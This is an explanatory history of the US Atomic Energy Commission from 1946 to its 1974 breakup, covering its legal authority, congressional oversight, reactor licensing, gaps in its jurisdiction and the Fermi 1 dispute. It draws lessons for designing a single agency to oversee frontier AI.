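# The US Atomic Energy Commission's authority over a whole technology, its 1974 breakup, and what they imply for a single frontier AI agency

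## What the Atomic Energy Commission was

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency that developed, promoted and regulated nuclear technology from January 1947 to January 1975. It made the country's nuclear weapons, owned the national laboratories, paid for reactor research, encouraged electric utilities to build nuclear power stations, and decided whether those stations were safe enough to run. In 1974 Congress abolished it and split its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took nearly everything else.

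The AEC gained some of these duties only in 1954, when a new law opened the technology to private companies. For its first seven years there was no private nuclear industry to promote or regulate, and weapons were by far its highest priority. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists three major functions for the agency after the 1954 law: continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from the hazards of commercial nuclear power. The same five commissioners oversaw all three.

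### From the Army to a civilian commission

On January 1, 1947, the new AEC took over the secret plants and laboratories that the US Army's Manhattan Project had built during the Second World War to make the first atomic bombs. These included the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that concentrated the fissionable form of uranium; the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium; and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The AEC also took over their equipment and staff.

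Congress and the president took almost a year after Hiroshima to agree on who should control atomic energy. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the fight as largely about whether civilians or the military would dominate the agency. The War Department drafted the first serious bill, which leaned towards military control. Atomic scientists objected loudly enough that the Senate set up a special committee under a freshman senator, Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who produced an alternative. President Truman also privately dropped the War Department's bill, partly because it would have left him little power to remove the people in charge, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of how Congress once oversaw the AEC. The law he signed on August 1, 1946 put civilians at the head of the agency and gave the armed forces a Military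 Liaison Committee with its own route to the president.

Although the commission was under civilian control, the 1946 law made weapons its main job. When the first chairman, David Lilienthal, wanted to give peaceful uses a high priority, Truman called him to the White House in March 1948 and told him to get on with producing bombs.

Congress chose a board over a single administrator because its members thought a group would make better decisions on matters this large by deliberating. The president appointed five full-time commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, for staggered five-year terms. A general manager under them ran the agency day to day, and four divisions handled production, research, engineering and military applications. Truman first chose Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority (a government-owned power company), along with a businessman, a newspaper editor,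 the financier Lewis Strauss, and one physicist, Robert Bacher. Strauss returned as chairman from 1953 to 1958, when the AEC was working out how to get private companies to build reactors.

The commission owned its plants and laboratories but kept the wartime practice of hiring contractors to run most of them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, for instance, and General Electric ran Hanford. The commission's own staff of roughly seven thousand in the 1960s understates its size, because its contractors employed more than a hundred thousand people on its work. It spent between two and three billion dollars in each year of that decade. Its laboratories by then included Argonne near Chicago, Brookhaven on Long Island and a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, added in 1952. The commission tested bombs in Nevada and the Pacific, and the stockpile it built peaked at about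 31,000 warheads in 1967. The laboratories also did a great deal of work besides weapons. Alice L. Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, credits research in the nuclear sciences with spreading the technology through science, medicine and industry.

The AEC's civilian power program was small compared with its weapons complex. Walker and Wellock report that in 1962 the country had fourteen power reactors running or under construction, none of them close to competing commercially with coal or oil. The AEC still told President Kennedy that nuclear plants might provide up to half of the nation's generating capacity by 2000. The people who wrote safety rules for those plants therefore worked in an organisation whose money and habits came mostly from work other than civilian power, and whose leaders had high hopes for the industry they were regulating.

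### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In the same 1946 law, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had eighteen members, nine from each house, and no more than five of each house's nine members could belong to the same party.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation, while joint committees of Congress usually only study a subject and report on it. Every bill from either house that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with legislative authority. An ordinary bill passes through a separate committee in each house, and if the houses pass different versions, a conference of members from both settles the differences. The Joint Committee instead sent identical reports to the House and the Senate, at the same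 time or within a few days. When the two houses did disagree, its own members made up the conference, and only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed one between 1958 and 1977.

Access to information mattered about as much to the Joint Committee as its procedural powers. The law obliged the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could demand to know about a decision while it was still pending. Other committees had no such access to secret atomic data. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He learned both after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. The committee also had about twenty staff to help it use this information, at a time when most standing committees could hire ten.

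In 1951 Congress added a legislative veto. Before the AEC could share restricted data with another country, it had to submit the proposal to the committee for thirty days, which gave members time to block it. Later amendments extended the requirement to other decisions, including long-term contracts for electricity. The committee seldom had to use the veto, because the threat was usually enough. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so a modern version of the committee could still require notice and a waiting period, but Congress would have to pass a law to block a decision. The AEC also came to need authorising legislation for its spending, first for new construction under the 1954 law and by 1963 for everything it did.

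The committee gained much of this power through practice, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to "personalities and circumstances" more than to any design of 1946. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, then began to urge a cautious AEC to expand its programmes. From 1955 to 1958 it fought Strauss over what he would tell its members and how quickly the country should build power reactors. After Strauss left, the two bodies worked so closely that Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred" understanding of which of them decided what.

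The committee's members also wanted nuclear power to succeed. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its "positive sense of mission" was more unusual than its joint membership or anything else about it. So the strongest outside check on the AEC usually pushed the agency to go faster. But in 1957 the committee forced the AEC to open its safety reviews to the public, which the agency did not want to do.

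### How a water-cooled reactor works

A water-cooled power reactor uses the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which turns a turbine. Its core holds thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Operators keep this chain reaction steady by sliding neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. Pumps drive water past the tubes to carry off the heat and slow the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is six or seven per cent of the reactor's full heat output, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant, and operators cannot stop it. It falls to about one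 per cent within hours, which is still enough to wreck a dry core. Unless emergency systems get water back to the fuel within minutes, the tubes overheat and burst, the fuel can melt, and radioactive material escapes into the building around the reactor, which must then contain it.

### The two-step licence and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

Under the 1954 law, the AEC approved privately owned reactors in two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed reactor, and if the AEC found the analysis acceptable, it issued a construction permit. When the utility had built the plant and the AEC was satisfied that it fully met the safety requirements, the AEC issued an operating licence, which let the utility load fuel and start up.

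Walker and Wellock explain that at the first step, the AEC would grant a conditional permit without a finished design if the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. Open safety questions could wait for the second step. In the 1950s there were many, including how radiation affects the materials in a reactor, how long steel lasts under stress there, and how water reacts with uranium and other metals in the core. Because the AEC wanted companies to try different designs, it could not write one standard for all of them and judged each application on its own.

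Officials knew that letting construction begin before they had answered every safety question was open to dispute, but they saw no other way for the country to have reactors soon. By the time the AEC came to the second decision, the company had already spent its money, so a refusal or a demand for major changes would cost far more than it would have at the start. But requiring every answer in advance might have stopped anyone from building the plants that would supply the operating experience.

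For each application, the AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the site, the construction specifications, the plan of operation and the safety features. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, then made its own review. Both sent recommendations to the five commissioners, who made the decision. The commissioners later passed this work to licensing boards but kept the right to review the boards' decisions.

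In 1947, well before it had any private reactors to license, the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller to evaluate the safety of reactors that its own laboratories and contractors proposed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes Teller's recollection that the committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1950, according to the American Nuclear Society, the AEC added a panel on where to put reactors, which considered factors such as earthquakes and groundwater. The panels' work overlapped, and in July 1953, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which still has that name.

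The safeguards committee's advice was not binding. The commissioners appointed its members, and its charter, the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* section, limits it to fifteen people serving four-year terms. They review licence applications and advise on hazards and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Until 1957 the AEC could also keep the committee's reports secret. That year the Joint Committee, angry that the AEC had withheld an unfavourable report, made the safeguards committee permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because the Joint Committee had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor owners. The commissioners could still overrule the safeguards committee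 after that, but the public could see when they did.

### Timeline, 1946–1977

The Joint Committee ended thirty-one years after the first atomic energy law. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gives the exact dates of the AEC's breakup.

- August 1, 1946: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the AEC and the Joint Committee.
- January 1, 1947: The AEC takes over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories.
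- July 1953: The AEC forms the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards from its two older panels.
- 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act lets private companies own reactors and tells the AEC both to encourage and to regulate them.
- January 1955: The AEC offers utilities research help and free use of fuel if they will build demonstration reactors.
- August 1957: Congress passes the Price-Anderson Act, which provides accident insurance and opens up the licensing process.
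- October 11, 1974: President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act, which splits the AEC in two.
- January 19, 1975: The NRC and ERDA begin work.
- September 20, 1977: The law in which U.S. Congress (1977) abolished the Joint Committee receives final approval, some six weeks after the House and Senate acted.
- October 1, 1977: ERDA becomes part of the new Department of Energy.

People designing oversight for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that run on them) cite the AEC as a rare American case of one agency with authority over almost all of a powerful new technology. They also cite it as a warning, because the agency built, paid for and promoted the things it was supposed to regulate, and Congress eventually broke it up.

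## What authority over a whole technology meant in law

An agency has technology-wide jurisdiction when the law defines its authority by a technology and that authority covers most of the technology's uses. Most regulators' authority is defined differently. Some cover a single hazard wherever it occurs. An agency responsible for radiation, for example, would inspect reactors, hospital X-ray machines and watch dials painted with radium. Others cover an industry whatever equipment it uses, as electricity price regulators oversee both coal and nuclear utilities. The AEC had authority over nuclear materials and equipment in weapons plants, power stations, laboratories and hospitals, and over little else.

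A nuclear power station could come under all three kinds of authority at once. Its owner needed an AEC licence for the reactor. But the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* left control over generating, selling and transmitting electricity to the agencies that already had it. A company that sold nuclear power wholesale across state lines was subject to the same federal power law as other utilities. If the station polluted a river, water agencies also had some authority.

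### The 1946 Act: ownership, secrecy and patents

Congress had to define the AEC's authority by things that officials could find and measure, because nobody can inspect "nuclear technology" in general. Anyone drawing a legal boundary around frontier AI would have to do the same. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* based the AEC's authority mainly on three kinds of material. "Fissionable material" meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the AEC determined could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. "Source material" meant uranium and thorium, the raw materials for making fissionable material. "Byproduct material" meant anything else that became radioactive when fissionable material was made or used. The Act also covered the plants that made fissionable material, the devices that used it, and information about both.

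Congress applied its strongest form of control, ownership, to fissionable material. All such material "now or hereafter produced" became the property of the AEC, which had to compensate anyone who already held some. The AEC was also to be "the exclusive owner" of the plants that made it, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC could lend hospitals and universities amounts too small for a weapon, but it kept ownership of the material. Congress controlled raw uranium less strictly. Private companies could mine and sell it, but they needed an AEC licence to transfer it once it had left the ground, unless the AEC considered the quantity unimportant.

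The 1946 law allowed civilian uses under licence in principle. The AEC first had to report to the president on the social, political, economic and international effects of a proposed use. The president then sent the report to Congress, which had ninety days to react before the AEC could issue any licence. A more important clause barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, except on a research scale. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this clause ruled out a private nuclear power station.

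Congress also made nuclear information secret by default. In most of government, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. "Restricted data" under the 1946 law meant "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and all data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. The only exception was data that the AEC had decided it could safely publish. As worded, the definition covered a professor's own calculation as well as a government report. Anyone who passed restricted data to others with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. But Congress also told the AEC to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas, and left it to decide how much to release.

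The patent rules also limited private control. Congress barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had sixty days to describe it to the AEC or apply for a patent. Patents on civilian uses were still allowed, but if an invention was essential, the AEC had to let every licensee use it for a reasonable royalty.

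These rules gave the AEC more authority than a regulator has, because the AEC owned the property instead of only setting rules for how others used theirs. Congress wrote in the law's opening section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, and that any legislation would therefore need revision.

### The 1954 Act: private reactors under licence

Congress revised the law eight years later. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes a 1952 Joint Committee study that found wide interest in nuclear power among private companies and concluded that the existing law stood in their way. President Eisenhower doubted that companies would take part without large subsidies, but he thought the country would get nuclear power sooner if they did. Congress argued over the new law for more than six months, with one of the longest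 filibusters in Senate history. According to Holl and colleagues, the argument was largely about who should own the industry. Democrats feared that the government would "give away" to private companies a technology that taxpayers had paid to develop.

The 1954 law kept weapons under government control but let a utility own a reactor if it had an AEC licence. The utility could not own the fuel, because enriched uranium and plutonium still belonged to the United States, and the AEC could charge licensees for using them. If a company's reactor made plutonium, the government took title to it and paid what the AEC considered a fair price. Reactor operators needed licences too. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the AEC could take back the fuel or order the plant to run. Companies could now see restricted data once their staff had passed a security investigation. Inventors could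 now patent ways of making fissionable material, though for some years the AEC could make them share the important ones.

Congress also gave the AEC the duty that later caused it the most trouble. The AEC had to run a programme that encouraged "widespread participation" in developing atomic energy and putting it to peaceful use, "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and public health and safety. Safety therefore limited promotion, and the AEC had no duty to encourage an unsafe reactor. But Congress did not say how safe a reactor had to be, and it left that judgement to the AEC, which also had to promote atomic energy.

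The AEC could issue a full commercial licence, for up to forty years, only after finding in writing that a type of reactor had practical value. Until then it licensed reactors as research and development, and Congress told it to impose on them only "the minimum amount" of regulation that would still protect security and public health. This put the lightest rules on the reactors that engineers understood least, although the AEC's duty to protect the public meant it could not excuse a known danger.

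### Scope and function

An agency's scope is how much of a technology it covers, and its functions are the kinds of work it does, such as building, funding, promoting, testing or regulating the technology. The 1954 law left the AEC's scope largely unchanged, because the agency already had authority over the same materials, plants, weapons and information. The law expanded its functions to include promoting and regulating a private industry.

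In *Containing the Atom*, the historian Walker (1992) describes the AEC after 1954 as "at once a promoter, a subsidizer, a supplier, a publicist, an educator", as well as a sponsor of research, an inspector, an enforcer and an arbiter. Few agencies have combined so many functions with so wide a scope, which is why people who discuss the AEC often treat its functions and its scope as one thing.

An agency's scope and its functions can vary independently. Congress could have set up an agency that inspected every reactor and every reactor-made isotope in the country but built and promoted nothing. That agency would have had the AEC's scope but only one of its functions. Congress could also have set up an agency with a narrow scope and several functions, such as one that designed, paid for and inspected only reactors for ships. The complaint that the AEC promoted the plants it licensed is about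 its functions. Taking promotion away from the AEC would not have answered the complaint that nobody in Washington was checking hospital radium, because that complaint is about scope.

The AEC's functions also varied from one part of the technology to another. Its authority covered its own weapons plants and laboratories as fully as a utility's reactor, but Congress did not require the AEC, or the contractors who ran its facilities, to get a licence for them. The AEC set and enforced the safety rules at those sites itself.

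### Cobalt, radium and X-ray machines

The AEC's authority had gaps, some of them odd. Hospitals treated cancer with gamma rays from radium, a natural element found in uranium ore, and later from cobalt-60, which engineers make by putting ordinary cobalt in a reactor. Either could do much the same harm to a patient or a careless technician. The AEC controlled the cobalt-60, because it had become radioactive in a reactor and so counted as byproduct material, but it had no authority over the radium. Nor could it regulate X-ray machines, which produce radiation from electricity and contain no radioactive material.

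The AEC's licensing authority could cover one radioactive form of an element but not another, depending on how each was made. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Byproduct Materials* lists cobalt-60 among the products of reactors and cobalt-57 among those of particle accelerators, which make materials radioactive by firing beams of particles at them. Under the 1946 and 1954 laws, the AEC could license only the reactor-made cobalt.

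The general definition of atomic energy was broad enough to cover the energy radium releases. In both Acts, Congress defined atomic energy as all forms of energy released in nuclear fission or "nuclear transformation", and radium gives off radiation because its nuclei change into those of other elements. But Congress attached the AEC's licensing powers to the listed materials, and radium was not on the list. An agency's actual powers depend on clauses like these, which may cover much less than the law's opening statement of purpose.

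Congress had two reasons for leaving radium and accelerator products outside the AEC's authority. The first was security. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* describes the 1946 law as focused on safeguarding materials that matter for fission, and radium could not be used as bomb fuel. The second was that states already had authority over these materials, and according to the NRC's *Radium Part 2: Trying to Close Pandora's Box*, the law avoided intruding on it. Security explains the AEC's control of plutonium better than its control of cobalt-60, which, like radium, cannot sustain a chain reaction and came under federal control because it was made in a federal reactor.

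A rule based on where a material came from is easy to apply, because an inspector needs to know only whether it was made in a reactor. But two equally dangerous sources can come under different authorities, or one of them under none. States filled the gap unevenly; according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), many had strong radium programmes but others did not. In October 1974, just as Congress was abolishing the AEC, a group of states asked for natural and accelerator-made materials to come under federal control, according to an NRC paper. The National Governors' Association recommended the same change in 1983, the NRC later noted. Five years later, Stello (1988), in *Naturally Occurring and Accelerator-Produced Radioactive Materials*, was still asking the NRC's commissioners whether they should seek the authority from Congress.

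Congress broadened the definition of byproduct material in August 2005, after the attacks of September 2001 had made officials worry about who could get hold of radioactive sources. The NRC's *Requirements for Expanded Definition of Byproduct Material* (2007) wrote the change into the agency's rules, adding radium-226 sources and materials made radioactive in accelerators, but not X-ray machines. The correction took almost sixty years, and the states had been asking the federal government for it for more than thirty.

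### Which materials the states could take over

In 1959 Congress allowed the AEC to sign an agreement with a state's governor and hand over to the state the regulation of byproduct material, source material, and fissionable material in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The AEC had to keep regulating reactors itself.

The Joint Committee explained the change in a report that the Eighth Circuit later quoted at length in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971). Radioactive isotopes were in wide use, the committee said, but their hazard was "local and limited" and resembled that of the X-ray machines and radium that states already regulated. Reactors were more dangerous, so they would stay with the AEC. The committee also wanted each material to be regulated and licensed either by the AEC or by the state, "but not by both".

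These agreements partly solved the problem the radium rule had created. The NRC paper reports that the states with agreements put radium and accelerator products under the same controls as the materials they had taken over from the AEC. In those states, a hospital could deal with one inspector for both its cobalt and its radium. The state had organised its work by hazard, although federal law was still organised by technology. But by 1975 half of the states had not signed. Hospitals there dealt with a federal agency for their cobalt and with the state for their radium, if the state regulated it at all.

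The AEC therefore kept jurisdiction over the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology and gave up day-to-day control of some of the rest. Congress could divide the work this way because the difference in danger was large and easy to describe. A lost medical source can injure people nearby, but it cannot melt down or become a nuclear bomb.

### Heated water at Vermont Yankee

A power reactor turns only part of its heat into electricity, and in the 1960s many plants discharged the rest into a river. In December 1966 the Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation, which ten New England utilities had set up, applied to build a reactor on the Connecticut River at Vernon, Vermont. Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts joined the AEC's hearing. They wanted to present evidence that, unless the company built cooling towers, the plant's warm water would reduce the oxygen in the river, leave it less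 able to absorb treated sewage, and keep salmon and other migrating fish from their spawning grounds.

The AEC's licensing board refused to hear the evidence because it regarded heat as outside the agency's authority. On the last day of the hearing, the company announced it would add cooling towers after all. The AEC's staff and its safeguards committee then reviewed the towers only for their effect on radiation safety. The states complained that the plans were too sketchy to show whether the towers would protect the river. The AEC issued the construction permit, and New Hampshire challenged the decision in court.

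New Hampshire argued that Congress had repeatedly told the AEC to protect "the health and safety of the public" and had never limited this to protection from radiation. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the First Circuit agreed that Congress had defined 29 terms in the Act but not health or safety. The judges found the ordinary meaning of the words tempting but rejected it, concluding that Congress had been thinking of the special dangers of radioactivity when it passed the 1954 law. The AEC had read its duty that way ever since, with the Joint Committee's apparent approval. Several members of Congress had recently introduced bills to make the AEC responsible for heat as well, and none had passed.

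The judges upheld the permit "with regret", seeing a "serious gap between the dangers of modern technology" and the protection that the law provided. The company still had to obey state and federal water authorities, as the AEC had pointed out, but New Hampshire's complaint was about timing. Congress had set up no procedure for considering a private plant's effects on a river before construction. Once the plant was running and warming the water, officials would have to choose between protecting the river and keeping the plant's electricity.

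So the AEC could refuse to license a reactor because of the radiation it might release, but not because its warm water would kill fish. The agency's authority covered nearly every use of nuclear technology, but not every harm from it. This division of labour was partly sensible, because coal plants also warm rivers and a water agency could set one temperature limit for both. The judges noted a dispute over whether the AEC or the Department of the Interior should regulate the warm water. They left the question to Congress, which within a year passed a law requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions.

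### Minnesota's stricter limits

Minnesota tried to regulate a reactor itself rather than ask the AEC to do more, as New Hampshire had. In May 1969 its Pollution Control Agency gave the Northern States Power Company a waste permit for a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi, with much tighter limits on radioactive discharges than the AEC's. The company sued that August, arguing that only the AEC could set such limits. It won in the district court in December 1970 and again, by two judges to one, in the Eighth Circuit.

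The case was closer than the result suggests. Everyone agreed that the company could obey both sets of limits by meeting the stricter one, and that Congress had never expressly made the AEC's authority exclusive. The majority inferred that it was exclusive, mainly from the 1959 law, in which Congress had said that a state "shall have authority" over certain materials while its agreement with the AEC lasted. The majority reasoned that Congress would not have needed to say this if states already had the authority. Congress had also preserved the states' power to regulate nuclear plants for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards", which implied that only the AEC could regulate those hazards.

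Judge Van Oosterhout, who dissented, thought an inference was too weak a basis for this when a state was trying to protect its citizens' health. He argued that Congress knew how to exclude the states expressly and had chosen not to. The 1959 hearings gave him good evidence. The Joint Committee's lawyer had asked whether the bill should say outright that states could not regulate reactors, using Minnesota's own rules as his example. Robert Lowenstein, an AEC lawyer, replied that the agency had considered such a clause and decided against it. He said it was "practically impossible" to define where exclusive federal authority began and ended, and that the courts could settle the details later. The committee's written report supported the majority, since it said plainly that reactors would remain the AEC's exclusive responsibility, but the text of the law did not expressly exclude the states.

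The majority also had a practical concern that states free to set stricter limits might be "so overprotective" that they held back nuclear power for no good reason. Congress wanted both industrial progress and public safety, the judges said, and had left the AEC to balance them. This argument depends on the AEC's duty to promote the industry. If Congress had told the agency only to keep radiation down, it would be harder to say that a state got in its way by keeping radiation lower still. The court did not try to settle the separate dispute over whether the AEC's own limits were strict enough.

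Under the law as it stood in 1969, a state could limit the temperature of the water leaving a nuclear power station but not its radioactivity, and the AEC could limit only its radioactivity. The Supreme Court affirmed the Minnesota decision on April 3, 1972, and the ruling soon affected other states. The Illinois Pollution Control Board, which had permit cases open for the Dresden, Quad-Cities, Zion and LaSalle nuclear stations, asked the parties how much of its authority was left. In *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Pollution Control Board*, an Illinois appeals court treated the Supreme Court's action as having settled that a state could not set its own limits on radioactive discharges.

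## The conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them

The AEC had to strike the balance described in the Minnesota case because it had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to regulate its safety. These duties conflict whenever a safety measure would delay the activity or deter people from it. An official who asks for another year of tests may make a reactor safer, but also delays the agency's own reactor programme by a year.

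Under a dual mandate, the pressure to weaken regulation comes from the agency's own legal duties, and an official who gives way to it is still doing part of the job. This differs from corruption, in which an official trades a decision for money or other private gain, and from capture, in which regulated companies come to control an agency's decisions. A dual mandate can weaken regulation even without either, so prosecutions and stricter lobbying rules would do little to prevent this.

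Promotion could weaken the AEC's regulation by four routes:

- **Budget.** Safety reviewers drew on the same budget as the people developing reactors, and the commissioners who divided it had promised Congress reactors.
- **Senior attention.** The commissioners also had bombs, laboratories and a new industry to think about. Walker writes that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power.
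- **Control of information.** The agency that wanted the public to accept reactors also decided what the public could read about their dangers, and it employed or paid many of the experts who might have disagreed.
- **Fear of discouraging investment.** Regulators who think a strict rule will drive companies away have a reason to write a milder one.

In February 1955 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". Two months later they discussed a rule requiring reactor operators to hold licences. The industry groups advising the AEC opposed it. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, suggested asking Congress to drop the requirement, partly because it would make work for the staff. Harold Price, whose division wrote the rules and reviewed applications, advised against this, saying the rule was fairly simple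 and would at first affect only four people, the operators of a research reactor at a college in North Carolina. The AEC kept the licence requirement, with an operating test and a medical examination, but let companies judge whether their operators were reliable. The wish to keep regulation light affected the rule but did not prevent it.

### The advisers' doubts about Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a 100-megawatt reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, had organised the company and led it. The company's trustees named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and people later called it Fermi 1.

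Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Such a reactor has no water to slow its neutrons, and the spare ones turn uranium-238, which does not readily split, into plutonium, which does. Liquid sodium carries off the heat very well, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

On November 29, 1955, part of the core melted in the AEC's small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho. The scientists were running a test that they knew might cause a meltdown. They planned to shut the reactor down quickly if it got too hot, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two shutdown methods. The incident took about two seconds. Engineers want a reactor's chain reaction to slow as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly controls itself. In the Idaho reactor, heat bent the fuel rods in a way that sped up the reaction.

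The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, considered Cisler's application on June 3, 1956. Three days later it told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the company could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. The advisers had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe there, but they considered it a bigger step beyond existing knowledge than any other reactor of its power that an industrial group had proposed. They doubted that the company could get the missing evidence before its planned startup unless the AEC expanded its own breeder research. They wanted more work on a larger experimental breeder that the AEC did not expect to run until 1959.

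The letter was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the panel's work on fast reactors, later told AEC staff that he was about 95 per cent confident the recommended tests would settle the matter, but that some colleagues were only 50 per cent confident. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the tests showed. Brooks thought the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against a licence. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

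Brooks also thought the advisers had a duty to take the most cautious view of the danger, and that the commissioners should then decide how much risk to accept, "taking into consideration the national importance of the program". The commissioners were also responsible for making the programme succeed.

### The withheld letter and the conditional permit

On June 28, 1956, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, Strauss told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend. He was answering a complaint that private companies were building reactors too slowly. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions into the subcommittee's record. Murray also wanted to speed up reactor development, and he cited the unsolved safety problems to persuade the subcommittee to restore research money it had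 cut. But he was worried about safety too, and went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, the same day.

Anderson asked the AEC for the letter. The AEC sent a copy on July 13 and asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential", but the committee sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused. The commissioners argued, reasonably, that advisers would write less frankly if they expected publication, and that readers who saw the letter alone would misunderstand an unfinished review. But Harold Price had given the company a copy in mid-June, so the applicant had read the experts' doubts about its reactor while the governor of the state where it would be built could not. When the commissioners realised this in October, they published the letter and told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality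 had been a mistake.

Price's staff agreed with the advisers about the known safety problems but were more optimistic about solving them. The company had promised to do many of the tests the advisers wanted, and the AEC planned more breeder research of its own. The staff recommended a conditional construction permit, which deferred the unsolved problems to the operating licence stage. On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against, and issued it on August 4.

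Commissioner Harold Vance explained at the meeting that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied on safety, but that waiting for that assurance here "might delay a very important program". He added that he would not have voted for the permit unless he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. His explanation is strong evidence that promotion affected a safety decision. The conflict led him to accept less evidence than usual before construction, though he still insisted on full evidence before operation.

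Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisory panel, did not think the AEC had overruled it. A week later, he told his colleagues that tying the permit to more research was "temporarily a happy solution". Anderson disagreed, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and said he would ask Congress to consider dividing the agency's promotional and regulatory work between two units.

### The unions' lawsuit

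On August 31, 1956, three labour unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo, including the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the unions had reasons besides safety. They wanted the government to build power reactors itself, an election was due that autumn, and Anderson had suggested to Walter Reuther, the auto workers' president, that his union step in. The AEC granted the hearing but left the permit in force, so construction continued.

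The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and produced the first public examination of a reactor's safety. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, testified that low-power tests could safely give warning of any instability at high power. Manson Benedict, one of the AEC's advisers, accepted the theory but wanted to know what had caused the Idaho meltdown before anyone tried the tests at Lagoona Beach. Four members of the advisory panel said they stood by their letter.

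The unions had trouble finding experts of their own. In December 1956 Price had written to AEC employees that they could not volunteer as witnesses for anyone but the agency, and to consultants that volunteering might break conflict-of-interest laws. The general manager narrowed the warning to consultants late in January, after the hearing had begun. No atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to the AEC's control over the field, since few experts would risk their careers. The AEC was more open with its documents, and declassified all or part of 58 of the 73 the unions requested.

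Halfway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to support the same reactor. The agency promised up to $4.45 million in research, advice and staff training over three years, and free use of nuclear fuel for up to five years. Negotiations had begun well before the dispute, and the AEC said the contract did not guarantee a licence. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". The Joint Committee refused to authorise the contract money and instead approved $1.5 million for breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories.

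The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, when construction had been going on for almost three years. The unions argued that so much investment would create irresistible pressure to let the reactor run. The commissioners called this "quite absurd", because the company had known from the start that it might never get an operating licence.

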